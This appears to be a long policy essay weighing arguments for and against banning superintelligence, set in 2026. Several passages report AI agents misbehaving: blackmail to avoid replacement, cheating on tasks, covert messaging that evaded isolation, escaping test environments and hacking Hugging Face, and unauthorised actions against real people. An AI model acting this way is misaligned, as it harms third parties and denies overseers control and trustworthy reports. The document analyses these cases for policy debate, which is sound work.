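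Some people object that researchers get such results by contriving the situation. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* discusses an Anthropic experiment in which models resorted to blackmail. Lynch, one of the researchers, described closing off the model's options until the harmful one was the best remaining way to reach its goal, but pointed out that the model could always have accepted being replaced. The cheating studies are less open to this objection, because nobody prompted the models to cheat. The security company Gray Swan also tests agents on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

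Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 the rate ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opponents of a ban can fairly take this as a sign that developers are learning to solve the problem, since one of the most capable models cheated least. AISI also found no clear tendency for cheating to rise with capability, and thinks much of the difference between models comes from how developers train them.

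But the second premise is that nobody can demonstrate control, and a low rate of cheating doesn't demonstrate it. If GPT-6.2 Astra's rate held across a million tasks, it would cheat in 8,000 of them, although everyday work probably prompts less cheating than Gray Swan's scenarios. AISI warns that more capable models may also cheat in ways that are harder to detect, in which case measured rates would be too low. Still, breaking a rule to finish a task is very different from resisting being switched off. The figures support the claim that control is unproven, but they don't establish that it will fail.

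Demanding proof of safety in advance has a precedent, though it might seem unfair because few technologies could have met that standard. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, describes the precedent in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, because there is no agreed theory of how such a system would behave.

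### Whether the loss could be reversed

Browne, who spent years working on nuclear disarmament, thinks superintelligence would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Unlike a warhead, a superintelligent system might improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. Bengio adds that bargains between rivals hold only while neither side is confident of defeating the other, and that people might not be able to maintain that balance with a system far more capable than they are.

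The evidence for this premise is indirect. In the December test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network, which is one of the abilities a system would need to spread beyond its owner's machines. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had announced the first model to complete its attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the harder company network took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

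However, the test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The test therefore did not show whether the model could stay in a network while its owners tried to force it out.

An obvious objection is that people could switch AI off, since they supply the electricity, cooling and repairs its chips need. This objection is strong for today's systems. It would be weaker for a system that had copied itself to computers in many countries, because shutting down one data centre would leave the other copies running.

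People may also become unwilling to switch the system off because they depend on it. In the podcast episode *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama worries that people will delegate too much authority to machines. Aguirre gives the example of a chief executive whose competitors all take advice from AI. Because the advice is good, the executive's job gradually shrinks to approving it. But people would hand over this authority through use, one decision at a time, and a law could require a human decision in courts or military commands without forbidding anyone to build the model. Fukuyama's worry is therefore a better argument for restricting uses than for banning development.

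No event so far comes close to an irreversible loss of control, so this premise remains a forecast. Supporters of a ban answer that direct evidence would come too late to be useful. The same is true of any irreversible disaster, including one that would never happen, so accepting the premise depends heavily on how plausible one finds Browne and Bengio's reasoning.

### Dangers before release

The fourth premise has much better evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's account of how its agents got out of their test environment in July. The trouble started in May and June, during training runs for research models that OpenAI never meant to release. The company had cut many of the agents off from the internet and from each other, but they found a way to use a piece of shared internal software to leave each other messages and reach the internet.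 One team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with a resulting breakdown in early July didn't understand its significance. Engineers rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the messages.

OpenAI then resumed a series of hacking tests, with weaker safeguards than it uses for its products, and agents that couldn't solve their tasks soon set up a new message board. The tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Stuck agents looked for solutions elsewhere and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An independent investigation by METR found that roughly 700 agents took part in this attack over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

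Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They carried on because, according to a published description of the test, the grader also checked the method. OpenAI's own grader didn't, so the break-in didn't improve the score.

No person ordered the attack, and no customer had access to the model mainly responsible for it. A law that applied only to products would have had nothing to regulate until Hugging Face was already a victim. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Yet the agents were pursuing a test result, not trying to take over anything for its own sake. Some of them refused to join in, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after a security alert.

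OpenAI's account also contains the best argument against drawing a broad conclusion from it. The company ran these tests without the protections it gives its public products. When it later ran the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. By late August, the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring system, and it found that the improved system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. On this view, the company made an avoidable mistake and the remedy is to enforce better precautions.

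OpenAI improved its security after the July failure, but its agents escaped again in September (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The second escape is evidence against the idea that a few wrong settings caused the July failure, though it doesn't prove that no precautions could work.

Testers also can't always keep every safeguard on, because they need to find out what a model can do without them. Even AISI, a public body whose job is to measure the danger, created some of its own while comparing seven models over 122 runs. It had allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking, to match what a capable human attacker could do. Stokel-Walker reported in August, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, that the agents took unauthorised actions online. AISI later said that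 the agents had acted against real people and organisations.

A model can also have a dangerous ability well before its developer decides to sell it. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had a "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company uses that label for a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

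This evidence justifies some control over what happens inside laboratories, but compulsory monitoring or secure test sites could provide it. The case for a ban also depends on the second premise, that if developers can't reliably contain today's agents, they have little reason to be confident about containing much stronger ones.

### Whether developers would stop by themselves

Each company in a race may prefer that everyone stop, but still prefer to continue if its rivals continue. Miotti points out that even if one scientist found a way to control superintelligence, nothing would prevent another company from going ahead without it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He says that only money and physical limits hold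 them back.

Aguirre lists four ways such a race can end. Governments can stop it by agreement or force, one competitor can win and stop the others, the competitors can destroy each other's ability to continue, or several can reach superintelligence at about the same time. He considers an uncontested win unlikely, because a nuclear-armed state that saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage would have good reason to attack first. A peaceful stop, he says, would need unprecedented coordination between countries. He concludes that the race can end only in catastrophic conflict or in a win for AI rather than for any group of people.

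The events of 2026 partly contradict the premise, because they show that companies sometimes slow down without a law. OpenAI paused a major form of training on its latest models after the July incident, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run, at what it called significant cost. According to Miotti, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because of its hacking ability.

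But these pauses were short or partial, and the companies set the terms. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after publishing its account of the July incident, and had to pause training again before the end of the month. The record suggests that a developer will stop to fix a problem it has seen in its own systems, but there is much less reason to expect it to stop for years over a danger that hasn't yet appeared while competitors carry on. Bengio compares AI developers to drug companies before strict regulation, when the companies took the profits and patients bore much of the harm.

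If developers gain an advantage by ignoring safety, the rule has to be compulsory and bind all competitors, which is why Miotti wants a treaty. This doesn't settle how strict the rule should be, because requiring every developer to hold a licence would also remove that advantage.

### Jobs and the concentration of power

Some supporters of a ban give reasons that would apply even if AI always followed instructions. Aguirre expects human-level AI to replace workers faster than society can adjust, until machines do all economically valuable work better than most people can. Safety features wouldn't help, because a company that replaces its staff with AI is using the product as intended. He also doubts that ordinary regulation would forbid such replacements.

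Mass unemployment would be a grave harm, but it is a weaker reason for a ban than loss of control. It would result from how AI is used, and people could see it happening. Governments could respond with taxes, income support or limits on dismissals, and could change course if the first attempt failed. Aguirre says humanity might adapt to such changes if it had much more time, so his argument supports slowing the technology down, or regulating how employers use it, more than it supports a prohibition that would end once scientists had solved the control problem.

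The argument from power is harder to answer with ordinary regulation. Bengio says that even if we knew how to control a superintelligence, the world would still lack institutions to stop its owner from using it against other people. The owner might be a company that captures its government, or a government that oppresses its citizens. Solving the control problem would make this danger worse, since whoever commanded a perfectly obedient system would have its full power. A ban that ended as soon as scientists could show control would therefore end just as this danger increased.

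Competition law, independent oversight and limits on surveillance could prevent some of these abuses while leaving development legal. They might fail if the owner gained a decisive military or political advantage before any regulator could act. The argument therefore supports a ban on the most powerful systems, but only regulation of weaker ones. A government that banned everyone else from building superintelligence but ran a secret project of its own would also create the concentration of power that Bengio fears.

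### Public consent

The last argument is that a few companies have no right to expose everyone to such a risk without their consent. The 2025 Statement made this its second condition, strong public support. Browne mentions the condition but signed because of the risk of extinction. Unlike patients invited to join a drug trial, who can refuse, people couldn't opt out of living with an uncontrolled superintelligence. Most of those affected would live in countries with no say over the laboratories.

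People don't individually consent to most technologies, though. Nobody held a referendum on electricity or the internet, and requiring one would have blocked much useful work. Defenders can answer that those technologies didn't threaten everybody with an irreversible loss, but then the argument from consent depends heavily on the third premise. Without that premise, elected legislatures could give consent in the usual way, by passing laws about AI and changing them when voters object.

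The argument supports a default under which development waits for a public decision. If well-informed voters chose to accept the risk, it would support letting development continue.

Supporters of a ban often point to the people who have endorsed one. Miotti mentions more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have warned of the danger and called for binding limits, up to and including a ban. Such lists show that concern extends across parties and professions, but not what the public thinks, because only people who agree sign them.

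An opinion poll with a random sample would be better evidence, but the results would depend heavily on the wording. Most people would probably say no if a pollster asked whether companies should be free to build machines that nobody can control. That answer wouldn't show whether they accept the third premise, or whether they would still favour a ban that took away an AI service they use at work. Pollsters would learn more by describing the proposed law, including its penalties and its effect on existing products, and asking the same people about a licensing system as an alternative. They would also have to survey people outside the countries where the laboratories are, since the argument from consent applies equally to them.

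## The case against prohibiting development

Opponents of a ban argue that it would cause deaths by delaying AI's benefits, let other countries take the lead, and require intrusive enforcement. They also argue that a ban is premature and that holding back progress now would lead to a sudden jump later. Some of these objections apply to any halt, while others apply only to one that is unilateral, open-ended, or badly drafted. Someone could reject the American bill on the latter grounds and still sign the 2025 Statement.

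### Lost benefits

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, expected more capable systems to speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower families' costs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, every year of delay would mean more deaths that AI could have prevented, though nobody can tell in advance who would die.

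In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, which is roughly 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive.

Suppose superintelligence would end all deaths if it went well and kill everybody if it went badly. If it were delayed by a year, about 62 million people, or 0.75% of humanity, would die in the meantime. For people now alive, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If a year of safety research would lower the risk from 5% to 4%, they should wait, because that would save about 82 million lives on average. If it would lower the risk only to 4.5%, they shouldn't, because that would save only about 41 million. And if the risk is 0.5% to begin with,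 a year's delay isn't worthwhile even if it removes the risk completely.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, the threshold falls by about half. It falls further if narrow AI, which most proposed bans would largely allow, could supply some of the same cures. Counting years of life instead of lives also favours waiting, because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would take decades of life from every child. This does not hold if AI can reverse ageing. If future generations count, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a long delay.

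Bostrom models the choice in years of life and assumes that AI would reverse ageing. The average person now alive has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone would have the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching at once therefore raises life expectancy for any chance of AI killing everyone, x, below 97%, because (1 − x) × 1,400 is then greater than 40. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

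A 97% risk of death would horrify most people, whatever it did for their life expectancy. Bostrom acknowledges that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He also adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. The delay that gives the longest expected life is then

(1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]

where p is the risk at the start, m is the yearly death rate now, n is the death rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula balances the risk that another year of research removes against the deaths during that year.

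*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes the following results for a world in which safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumption | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
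| The same discount, and life after AI is twice as good | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same again, but extra years matter less to people who have many | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These figures weaken the case for a ban less than Bostrom's comparison with surgery suggests. Somebody who puts the risk at 50% would want to wait about seven to eleven years, longer than most proposed pauses. The model's more startling results arise when waiting achieves little. If safety research made no progress and every year of life counted equally, launching immediately would be best in the model even at a 95% risk, because everybody now alive would otherwise die anyway. With the 3% discount instead, never launching would be best at a risk of 50% or more.

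The short delays also depend on a high death rate. Bostrom sets it at 2.5% a year, because that rate gives people an average of 40 more years. The actual rate is 0.75%, since much of the world's population is young. Putting 0.75% in the formula lengthens the best delay at a starting risk of 20% from eight months to more than eleven years. Using 0.75% overcorrects, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but a delay of eight months is clearly too short on Bostrom's own reasoning.

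The most common criticism is that the model counts only people now alive. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work. In a 2003 paper, he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely. Defenders of the newer model can point out that governments seldom give much weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, but the model also leaves out the wish of many living people for their grandchildren to have a future. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the newer paper as a case for speeding AI up, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

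Living people also have conflicting interests. A man of 85 with heart disease may have little to lose from an early launch, while his healthy granddaughter could wait thirty years for a safer one. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off would favour moving faster, since the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose. This complicates the argument from public consent, because a vote to wait would harm a minority who can't wait that long.

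Bostrom advises developers to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before they deploy it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help them. His plan works only if developers can contain the finished system while they study it. OpenAI failed to contain much weaker agents during tests in July 2026. If a superintelligence could escape in the same way, a pause before deployment would start too late.

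### Competition between countries

The argument from competition assumes that rivals would keep developing general-purpose AI, that the leader would gain a lasting advantage, and that a rival's lead would be worse than the danger of building the system at home. ITIF argues that an American ban would give China a strategic advantage "without eliminating the underlying risks". The point about risks holds for any danger that crosses borders, since an uncontrolled system built in China would also threaten the United States.

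President Trump has taken much the same view. When a journalist asked him on 13 September whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some guardrails might be needed but didn't specify any, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of things that he said wouldn't happen (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

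On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Three days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had refused to cooperate despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping.

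China's government also rejected the case for slowing down, at least as American executives made it. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called for open and inclusive development and said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). But Chinese officials don't dismiss the risks. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security wanted to speed up work on a system for managing them, and that Xi has called for a global framework.

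Guo was responding to Amodei's September essay. Amodei had two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

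- each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress;
- democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with checks on compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but the limits on pace would depend on others. Some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed with him. Their support weakens the claim that companies will always race, but it isn't an offer to stop. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

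Others doubt that the companies should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that companies design for themselves might protect whichever company is ahead.

China has a similar reason to be suspicious of the plan. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. He wants China to cooperate in slowing AI development while the United States keeps its lead. A government that is behind has little to gain from this bargain unless it fears losing control of AI more than losing the race.

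Whether the two governments can reach an agreement depends on whether each would prefer a joint halt to winning. If so, each mainly needs evidence that the other has stopped, which inspectors could provide. If each would rather win while the other halts, neither can rely on the other's promise, and a treaty would have to make cheating leave a government worse off than complying. Trump's remarks suggest that he wants to win. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) concludes that serious cooperation is unlikely until after a major incident.

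Supporters of a ban can answer that a lead in building something nobody can control isn't worth having. This is a good reply to someone who accepts that nobody can control it, but Trump doesn't. Supporters can also reply that a country with a lead can pause for a while without falling behind. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the front-running developer is only a few months ahead.

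The competition argument is therefore strong against a long ban in one country but weak against a treaty that binds all the leading countries. The Sanders–Casar bill falls in between, because the government would seek international agreements but American companies would have to stop before any other country had signed.

### Surveillance and the concentration of power

A ban works only as well as it is enforced, and Bostrom worries that enforcement could itself be dangerous. A government might build a powerful system of control to find forbidden AI work and then use it for other purposes. A tightly enforced international ban would carry a similar risk on a larger scale, because it would leave nowhere for development to continue and might lead towards a global totalitarian system. If countries enforced the ban loosely, the work would continue in secret programmes and in the states least willing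 to cooperate.

The amount of surveillance a ban requires depends on what it forbids. Training a leading model takes a large building full of chips, and inspectors could watch a few hundred such buildings without monitoring private communications. But police would have to search private computers to enforce the American bill's ban on possession against hobbyists.

Even a ban that begins with large data centres might have to become more intrusive over time. A training run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the American bill, would take about a month on 10,000 chips of the type that companies bought in 2023. If better methods halved the computing power needed for the same result each year, then after ten years one of those chips could produce that result in under ten months. The regulator would then have to watch small offices as well as data centres, or restrict research into better methods,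 which is much harder to define.

An exemption for national security could also concentrate power. Bostrom thinks it would push AI work from companies into the military, which would be less transparent and put more emphasis on destructive uses. The leaders who controlled the only advanced systems might use them to stage a coup. A ban could avoid this by covering government projects too, but governments would then have to let inspectors into some of their most secret sites.

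Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that allowing development also threatens freedom. A company or government that commanded an obedient superintelligence could watch everyone far more easily than inspectors enforcing a ban could. The comparison favours a ban if inspectors check chips and buildings, but is much closer if they have to check what people know or keep on their laptops.

### Stored-up chips and ideas

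A halt to training wouldn't necessarily stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better algorithms. When the halt ended, developers could use all the accumulated chips and algorithms at once. Bostrom warns that the resulting jump could be riskier than steady progress, and that people would have lost the chance to learn from weaker systems.

If the stock of chips and the efficiency of training both doubled every year during a three-year halt, a developer could then train a model with 64 times as much effective computing power as before. Without the halt, the increase would have come in yearly steps, and users could have found each model's faults before the next arrived.

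Chip makers might slow down if nobody could train larger models, but companies would still buy chips to run the models they already had. A ban could limit chip production as well, but that would seriously harm everyone who uses chips for something else. The simplest answer is to end the halt gradually. A regulator could let permitted training compute grow fourfold a year, counting gains in efficiency, which would spread the same 64-fold increase over three years. It would have to keep to that schedule while companies with idle chips lobbied for a faster one.

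This objection applies to temporary halts but not to a permanent ban, so it counts against a pause of a few years as a compromise. It also leaves out the safety research that would continue during the halt. The jump would be less dangerous if researchers had learned how to control the new systems before anybody trained them. Amodei thinks that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine" for such research. If he is right, a halt in training could be productive as long as researchers kept access to the existing models.

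### Whether a ban is premature

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has compared restrictions on superhuman AI to banning jet engines in 1920. The first jet aircraft didn't fly until 1939. A legislator in 1920 couldn't have known which designs would be dangerous or how to make them safe, and a ban might have prevented modern air travel. LeCun also argues that today's language models won't lead to human-level AI by themselves. If he is right, a ban on training larger ones would forbid the wrong technology and might not cover the one that does lead there.

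The comparison with jet aircraft is right that engineers learn about safety by studying failures. Two Comets, early British jet airliners, broke up in the air in 1954. Investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue, and manufacturers used the findings to build safer aircraft. A committee could not have worked all this out before jets were built.

LeCun's comparison with aircraft assumes that people would survive a serious AI accident and could then withdraw the product. The Comet met those conditions, since its crashes killed a few dozen people and the authorities could ground the remaining aircraft. Supporters of a ban reject the assumption for superintelligence because they think the first serious accident might be irreversible.

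The comparison with regulating an engine before its invention also seems weaker in 2026. Amodei now wants to slow AI development, but he says that doing so made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, and studying their dangers would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thinks the newest models are more informative because researchers can now examine real cases of AI agents cheating and breaking into networks. These cases don't show that superintelligence is near, but they give regulators much more evidence than a legislator had in 1920.

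Acting too early still has drawbacks. Bostrom points out that people who live through a pointless pause may refuse a useful one later, and that experts who warn of a catastrophe that doesn't happen may lose their credibility. A legislature could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a test result or an incident that would start the halt. That would answer the objection that the time isn't right, although someone would still have to design a test that measured the danger.

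### Permanent, national and badly drafted bans

In his September 2026 post, Gary Marcus accepts a temporary pause but not a permanent ban by one country. The arguments from lost benefits and from competition are weaker against this position, provided that the pause ends and other countries join it.

A later Congress could repeal a permanent ban, but opponents would need a majority in both houses and normally the president's signature. If the ban had an end date, its supporters would instead need new votes to extend it. Even a temporary pause may last longer than intended. Bostrom compares it to standing at the edge of cold water and deciding, minute after minute, not to jump in yet. Officials could likewise keep postponing a launch, each time for a reason that seemed sensible.

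The 2025 Statement names conditions for lifting its ban, to avoid making it permanent or setting a fixed length. Fewer people would support a permanent ban. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Some of the other 70% may still want a prohibition that ends when the system is safe.

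Bad drafting can make any ban harder to defend. If the American bill outlaws models already in use, people would lose some of the benefits ITIF wants to protect, even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Bostrom warns that a hurried law could also produce "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms and the danger stays the same. He thinks allowing development once a system met safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but he doubts anyone could specify the standards precisely enough.

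Even the vocabulary is unsettled. On the day of the White House accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage and asked Congress to write the term into law. If Congress did so and also passed the Sanders–Casar bill, two federal statutes would use almost the same term, one for all AI and the other for the kind it prohibits.

In November, Amodei (2026) reaffirmed his opposition to a halt in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts his optimism about the outcome without really arguing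 for it. The objection matters because supporters of a ban deny that people can build AI safely, and if they are right, the other two reasons are much weaker.

Yet Amodei, a company head who rejects a pause, proposes legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a controlled pace of progress. Casar, a congressman who wants a permanent ban, has a "skinny bill" that would also target recursive self-improvement. Both therefore want the law to limit how far AI can build its own successors, and they would have to specify which kinds of research that limit covers.

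## The objection that no one can say which ideas would be banned

Many critics argue that a legislature couldn't specify what it was forbidding, because AI advances through ideas and nobody can tell in advance which ideas will matter. Stuart Russell made this argument six years before he signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

### Where the objection comes from

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, gives an example of how badly experts predict breakthroughs. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A government that had tried to prevent atomic weapons in 1932 by listing dangerous ideas would have left out the chain reaction.

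Later in the book, Russell doubts that people could avoid the dangers of superhuman AI by banning research. Researchers make progress towards general-purpose AI largely by solving mathematical problems on whiteboards, and nobody can know beforehand which ideas and equations to forbid. Often the researchers are working on something else, such as a game or a medical program. He concludes that governments and companies are very unlikely to end AI research, and he proposes a different way of building AI.

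In *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Russell approving of the blogger Scott Alexander's remark that neither sceptics nor believers think anyone should "start trying to ban AI research". Hanson points out that Russell asks for much more than this suggests. Russell wants the whole field to stop building machines that pursue simple fixed objectives, such as minimising travel time in a navigation program. So Russell does name an idea he wants researchers to give up, though he hopes to achieve this by persuasion rather than prosecution.

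Russell does not think that research is beyond anyone's control. Alexander reports in *Book Review* that when other experts say it is, Russell points to the ethical agreements that already restrict gene editing. His objection to a ban is therefore only that scientists cannot agree to avoid research they cannot identify.

A panel convened by Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence made a related argument in 2016, that trying to regulate AI in general would be a mistake because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly from one field to another. This is a good argument against a single law for spam filters, cars and medical scanners, but a much weaker one against a ban on one kind of system, because a city can ban lorries over 18 tonnes without defining transport. The panel also had little reason to consider such a ban, since it thought superhuman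 robots were probably impossible.

In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey written more than a decade ago, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy discussed bans and reported an argument by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt that no clear line separates narrow AI from human-level AI, and that attempts to draw one had failed. Sotala and Yampolskiy also saw no clear line between safe and dangerous research, and knew of no case in which people had permanently given up such a versatile technology. They didn't think giving up the technology was realistic and supported regulation, though they weren't sure which kind.

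Yampolskiy now defends the American bill against the complaint that its terms are vague. His two positions are compatible, because experts may be able to judge particular cases even if nobody can say in advance exactly what the ban covers. But a researcher would then find out only after doing the work whether it was banned.

### Four claims that need separate answers

The objection combines four claims: that nobody can foresee which ideas lead to general-purpose AI, that the same mathematics has harmless uses, that nobody can police ideas, and that a vague criminal law is unjust. Someone could accept any one of them and reject the rest.

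The claim about foresight has the best support, as Szilard's walk suggests. The main reply is that a law doesn't have to name the ideas it covers. Murder law, for example, forbids killing with a certain state of mind, so it covers poisons that nobody has discovered yet. Legislators could similarly forbid running a certain kind of experiment, pursuing a goal such as building a superintelligence, or using more than a set amount of computing power. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks for a rule about goals, one that would ban research aimed at making something more capable in general than humanity. It excludes answers such as chip controls.

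This reply shows that legislators can write a ban without knowing which ideas are dangerous. It doesn't show that the ban would work, because the decisive idea might come from someone who had no forbidden goal and used very little computing power.

The objection is harder to answer when an idea also has harmless uses. A better way to train neural networks helps both a hospital trying to find tumours and a company trying to build a superintelligence. Legislators can exempt work on particular applications, and projects that use the same mathematics may still differ in purpose and scale. But an exemption for the hospital covers only its own use of the method, and once its researchers publish the method, the company can use it too. A government has to accept this or restrict publication, which would also slow down medicine.

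Yudkowsky and Soares answer the claim about policing in *Why a research ban?*, a page on their book's website. They concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about better algorithms in private, and that some people might set up underground networks. But they expect a ban on publishing such algorithms to deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. They think police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest, who would also lose most of their funding.

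The 99.9% is a guess, and what it implies depends on the size of the group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. It also estimates that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI. If one in a thousand defied the law, that would be about 70 of the conference-goers, whom police could plausibly watch, but 10,000 out of every ten million people with basic knowledge.

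Scher and colleagues propose that officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They think intelligence agencies would notice a large secret project, but admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might go unnoticed. Their estimates count only people. According to Amodei, AI was already helping to build its successors by September 2026, so a small group with access to a strong model could now do more research than a group of that size could do alone.

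The last claim is that a ban would be unjust to researchers who can't tell whether an experiment is legal. A legislature can reduce this problem by punishing only intentional acts, creating an office that answers questions in advance, or letting officials publish detailed rules. Drafters don't always manage this. The present bills, for example, define superintelligence vaguely. But a very precise law could defeat its own purpose, because a government that published a list of forbidden algorithms would be telling every rival laboratory which ones were worth trying.

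### The British ban on a research goal

ControlAI's draft bill contains the clearest example of a law that forbids research without naming a method. Section 6 creates a category called "precursor accelerants", which are scientific or technological objectives that, if achieved, would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The home secretary must list one objective, the automation of AI research and development, and may add others with Parliament's approval.

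The draft defines this objective as enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research while acting with "material autonomy". This research includes choosing hypotheses and network designs, training and testing models, producing training data, designing reward systems, managing whole research projects and designing specialised chips. A system has material autonomy if it decides or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

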